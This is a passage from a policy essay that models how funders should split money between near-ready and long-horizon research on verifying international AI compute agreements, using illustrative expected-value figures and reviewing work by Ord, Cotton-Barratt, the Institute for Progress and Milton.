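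One more unit of near-ready work, such as $100,000 spent on inspection procedures, is worth *a* if the window opens early. It is worth a smaller amount, *c*, if the window opens late, because the chips and the rules may have changed by then. One more unit of long-horizon work is worth nothing in an early window and *b* in a late one. However, other people would later do a fraction *r* of that work anyway, so the funder can take credit only for the rest. The next dollar should go to long-horizon work if:

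q × b × (1 − r) > p × a + q × c

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance of an agreement in the early window, a 40% chance of one in the late window, and a 30% chance of none. Near-ready work is worth 1 in the early case and 0.2 in the late one. Long-horizon work is worth 2, because a durable deal would do more good than a hurried one.

Near-ready work is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.38. If other people would do half of the long-horizon work anyway, funding it is worth 0.4 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.40, which is almost the same. If they would do 80% of it and the funder's view of the dates stays the same, that value falls to 0.16, less than half the value of near-ready work.

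The value of *r* varies between projects because it depends mainly on how much of the work a larger workforce could do quickly after a first deal. Adapting finished software to many types of chip might have an *r* of 0.9, which would give it a score of 0.08 with the same figures. A first physical prototype might have an *r* of 0.2, which would give it a score of 0.64. A funder can learn more by estimating *r* for each proposal than by looking for one answer for all long-horizon work.

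Near-ready work can be replaceable too. If officials would do 30% of it themselves once a crisis began, its score would drop from 0.38 to 0.29.

### Why the answer is usually a split

The inequality determines only which kind of project should get the next dollar. If the funder kept spending on that kind, its best projects would run out and the other kind would become the better choice.

If each doubling of the field's spending on one kind of work adds the same benefit, the next dollar is worth that work's score from the model divided by what the field already spends on it. The field does best when the next dollar is worth the same for both kinds of work, which happens when it divides its money in proportion to their scores. With scores of 0.38 and 0.40, long-horizon work has the higher score and gets 51% of the money.

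The table shows how the split changes with *r*. The last column shows how likely an early window would have to be for the two scores to tie, if the total chance of a window stayed at 70%.

| Share others would do anyway (r) | Long-horizon score | Long-horizon share of the field's budget | Early chance at which the scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 68% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 51% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 30% | 12% |
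| 0.9 | 0.08 | 17% | 0% |

Two funders who agreed about *r* could disagree widely about the dates and still choose similar splits. But a funder who thinks *r* is 0.8 would put the next dollar into near-ready work even if the chance of an early window were only 15%. Some of the field's money would still go to long-horizon work.

These percentages apply to the whole field. Suppose other funders have already put $15 million into long-horizon work and $5 million into near-ready work, and a new funder has $10 million. To bring the total of $30 million close to an even split, the new funder should put about $9.6 million into near-ready work.

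### What earlier writers concluded

People who worry about existential risks, such as human extinction, have argued about this timing question for more than a decade. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares looking ahead in time to being nearsighted. Someone who starts on a distant danger may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway. He thought that specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth of what it would be later, but that early work that recruited people or improved the field's direction could be worth ten times as much.

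Ord made an exception for work with many stages that must be done in order. He was less certain of this than of his other points, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. This is one reason to estimate how much serial time each verification project needs before using that time to justify starting early.

When Ord wrote, the experts he cited expected human-level AI in about 25 to 35 years. Verification researchers preparing for a deal in 2028 know roughly which companies, chips and governments it would involve, so they have little trouble predicting which work will be useful. This is harder to predict for a deal in 2035, so Ord's argument favours preparing for it by training engineers and building shared test equipment over perfecting a device for one generation of chips.

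Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reached a different emphasis by looking at how much work each scenario would receive. He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. An extra year of work therefore matters less when many other people will also work on the problem. His first model is:

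value of soon work ÷ value of later work = P × N × T

*P* is how likely the soon scenario is relative to the later one. *N* compares how well today's work is aimed at each scenario. *T* is the total work the later problem will eventually receive, divided by the total the soon problem will receive.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three factors comparing the soon scenario with the later one. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So work on the soon scenario looked about three times as valuable, even though they thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely. Under his second model, which assumed that work done today attracts more work in future, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable.

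He drew only weak conclusions because the estimates varied so much. For the first model, the ratio ranges from about 0.1 using the lowest estimates to about 150 using the highest.

In the earlier example, today's 50 researchers supply 100 person-years before a first deal, and 10,000 newcomers would supply 10,000 in the year after it. By Cotton-Barratt's logic, an extra person-year before the first deal would count a hundred times as much towards that deal as towards the durable one. But this assumes that a person-year in 2030 can replace one in 2027, which isn't true of the serial steps.

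### The recent replies

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. Transformative AI here means AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of technological progress. Ord recommends hedging against early dates but thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. For example, a book takes about five years to have an impact. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

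A verification tool is a riskier investment than a book because it needs two governments to sign an agreement. In the model above, the early window has a 70% chance of not opening, but a late one has only a 40% chance of opening. A funder who applied Ord's discount without allowing for this would overvalue long-horizon tools.

One reader replied to Ord that most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. In the model, this means a higher *c*. If *c* were 0.5, near-ready work would score 0.50 and win even at an *r* of 0.5. A *c* that high could be right for inspection training, but is less likely to be right for a satellite survey of data centres, which would soon be out of date.

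*Timelines to what?* (2026), another reply, proposes weighting each period by how important its decisions are and how much one person's work could affect them. It starts with 15% of the important decisions falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then triples the first figure, because few people are working on the problem now and the situation is easier to understand, and divides the last by three. After rescaling, the period before 2029 has 44% of the weight.

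This result depends mostly on the multipliers, which according to the essay could be totally wrong. If the first multiplier were 1.5 instead of 3, the period before 2029 would get 28%. A funder using the model above also risks double-counting, because the threefold bonus partly reflects the larger number of people who will work on AI risk later, which *r* already covers.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note about reducing the risk of an AI takeover, gives different advice to workers and funders. People who already have the right skills should probably focus on shorter timelines, but money achieves more on medium ones, such as full automation of AI research by 2035. This is because it takes time to start organisations and train people, and funders might later be able to pay for AI systems that do the work of human researchers.

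However, Forethought was thinking of funders trying to spend tens of billions of dollars. A private verification funder might have $10 million, which a few engineering teams could use within a couple of years. That money could also noticeably enlarge the field today, but it would hardly matter after a first deal if the deal led governments to spend billions on verification.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people should specialise in different dates even if they agree on the probabilities. In verification, a former weapons inspector could prepare for an early deal while a chip designer worked on a later one. If the funder moved both to whichever deal scored slightly higher in the model, it would waste much of their skill.

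*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems may take up unfinished projects that would have taken people decades, and will do them better if people already understand the problem well. If so, a funder might pay for a clear list of what a proof of training must show, but leave much of the programming to later AI systems.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds *p* and *q* fixed, but a convincing demonstration might make leaders more willing to sign. Suppose one unit of work raised *q* by one percentage point, and all the tools available by then were worth 50 units in a late deal. This effect alone would add 0.5 to the work's expected value, more than either side of the original comparison. The historical evidence for such an effect is weak, so a funder should ask which officials a demonstration is meant to persuade and what they have said they need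 to see.

The model also allows only one window, though an interim deal could lead to a durable deal. If half of the early deals did so, the chance of using the long-horizon tools would rise by 15 percentage points. But a large new workforce is most likely in those cases. If *r* were 0.9 in them, they would add only 0.15 × 2 × 0.1, or 0.03, to the long-horizon score.

The value of research on one method also depends on progress on others. Suppose a durable deal needs both a reliable count of the chips and a reliable check on what they do. Raising the chance that the second check is ready by 10 percentage points raises the chance of having both by 5 points if the count has a 50% chance of being ready, and by 9 points if it has a 90% chance. Work on chip records that achieved this improvement in the count would therefore make long-horizon research on the second check nearly twice as valuable.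 A funder who divided the budget by scoring each method separately would miss this.

An untested tool can do harm if governments trust it. Suppose a tool is worth 1 if it works, but −3 if it has a flaw that lets one side cheat. With an 80% chance that it works, its expected value is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. With a 70% chance, the expected value is −0.2, and governments would do better without it. This risk applies particularly to tools that researchers rush to finish for an early window.

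A funder can commit money in stages. Suppose a device would cost $10 million to develop, including $2 million for a prototype that has a 50% chance of showing that the design won't work. Paying for the prototype first lowers the expected cost from $10 million to $6 million. The funder can also look again at the dates before paying the other $8 million.

### Work that would be useful at either date

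A project that helps in both windows doesn't need to be the best choice for either. If there is a 70% chance that some window opens, a project worth 0.6 in either one would score 0.42 if nobody else was going to do it, slightly more than the near-ready and long-horizon work in the first example. Four kinds of work are good candidates.

Attack-testing shows negotiators in an early deal which tools they can't rely on, and shows engineers preparing for a late deal what to fix. It is also cheap to start. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (August 2026) suggests having experts look for weaknesses in a design before anyone builds it. They might notice that a state could blackmail an employee or tamper with the hardware at the factory, risks that a test on a finished device would probably miss.

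Power meters are a good example of why red-team tests are worth funding. Training usually draws more power than inference, with sharp peaks when thousands of chips work in step. According to the Institute for Progress, early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial if the operator isn't hiding anything, but nobody knows whether it would still work if the operator were trying to disguise training. If a red team could easily make training look like inference, a funder would know not to buy thousands of meters.

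**Attestation software** could support private model tests on chips already on sale. Much of it should also be useful on later, more secure chips, where a Verifier will still need to identify disguised code. The parts tied to one manufacturer's chips will need rewriting, so funders should favour code for reviewing tests and interpreting reports that works across manufacturers' chips.

**Taps that fit existing chips** would be ready for an early window only if engineers had time to build and install them before it opened. But today's chips could still be a problem in the 2030s, and a late deal would need some way to monitor them. Baker and colleagues call for a way to use the data passing between chips to check that a cluster ran only its declared work. Researchers could develop this with recorded data before choosing a physical design, and the results could be useful with several kinds of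 tap.

A country can hold **trial inspections** at its own sites without any foreign government's permission. Between 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. A similar exercise at a data centre could show how long it takes to count the chips and what an inspector might learn by accident. Negotiators could use the results at once. The exercise would also train people, and much of that training would keep its value because a later deal would still need people to install equipment and check seals.

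These four projects shouldn't take the whole budget. They would not produce a sealed enclosure or a proof of training. If everyone chose only projects useful at both dates, nobody would start the slow, serial work that a durable deal might depend on.

### What people in the field recommend

The Institute for Progress wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to help lead a consortium with AI companies and philanthropists. The consortium would first decide what it needs to verify and by when, then give grants, arrange access to hardware and organise prizes. It would also build a pilot data centre where the different checks work together. The institute also asks for a research programme at the National Science Foundation, in addition to its proposals for DARPA and the intelligence agencies.

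The intelligence work is mostly for an early deal, the pilot data centre is more likely to help with a later one, and the test hardware would be useful for either. The institute wants to make "multiple parallel bets" but doesn't say how much money each should get, so anyone with a limited budget has to decide that themselves.

Smaller prizes are one way to limit the risk of backing slow research. A funder would describe a problem, such as producing cryptographic proofs faster, and pay only if someone solved it. This approach suits problems with a clear test for success. It is less suited to teams that need expensive hardware before they can start, so the institute's contest of mock agreements would provide equipment.

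The recommendations also have to make sense if the danger is smaller than expected. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also wrote the institute's report, says that policies should have low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Verification tools could meet that standard. For example, AI companies might use them to show each other that they had kept dangerous virology data out of their training. Such uses would add value in the model's assumed 30% of cases where no treaty window opens.

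In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager also argues for more than one kind of verification, but his two kinds are tools for checking systems under one's own control and tools for checking systems that somebody else controls. He worries that safety research alone may not make AI safer, because competing developers could use each improvement to take more risks for better performance. They might hold back if they could verify that their rivals were doing the same. He doesn't say whether near-ready or long-horizon methods should come first.

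Tom Milton gives the most detailed plan for a modest budget in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. He wants the UK's AI Security Institute to start a verification team. The team would first review existing pilots, and might try to disguise training as inference to test whether the pilots' checks detect it. This step would need no outside grants. The institute would then ask AI companies which checks they want, fund new groups, and host joint experiments with industry and other governments. Most of this work would be useful at either date, so the plan does well in the model.

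Milton thinks £10 million would put the UK in the lead in verification research. He estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million to £10 million, on technical verification research aimed at international coordination. He also estimates that about 15 engineers work on it full time. The grants for hardware research that Baker and colleagues found for 2024 and 2025 are on a similar scale.

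These totals don't separate near-ready from long-horizon work, but the named grants lean towards hardware. Baker and colleagues' list of research problems does too, partly because their research was unclassified. It includes no problems for whistleblower programmes, interviews or intelligence. A funder who chose projects only from this list could neglect the methods that an early deal would need most.

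Equipment could also take up much of a small budget. The Institute for Progress says an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, possibly more than the field has ever spent. It suggests asking AI companies and cloud providers to donate hardware. With donated hardware, a £10 million programme could spend most of its money on people.

American public money could make the research budget much larger. The National Science Foundation has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme for technical problems that universities and companies struggle to solve. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests using it for verification, but the money isn't reserved for that. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, though this would have to pay for much more than verification.

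### Who benefits from the recommendations?

Milton runs Amodo and openly says that he is promoting his own business. He expects that companies supplying these tools to data centres could become very valuable. His spending estimates may be right, since few people know the field better, but they also support his argument that a small grant would achieve a lot. Similarly, Lucid Computing and others are already developing the idea for the contest that the Institute for Progress recommends.

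In such a small field, a funder who avoided everyone with a commercial interest would exclude much of the available expertise. It would be more practical to pay separate teams to attack the equipment, and to require everyone to publish failures, as Lucid's government-funded red team already does. The funder should also not let the companies that sell a device decide which treaty rules it needs to check, because they may prefer rules that suit their existing product.
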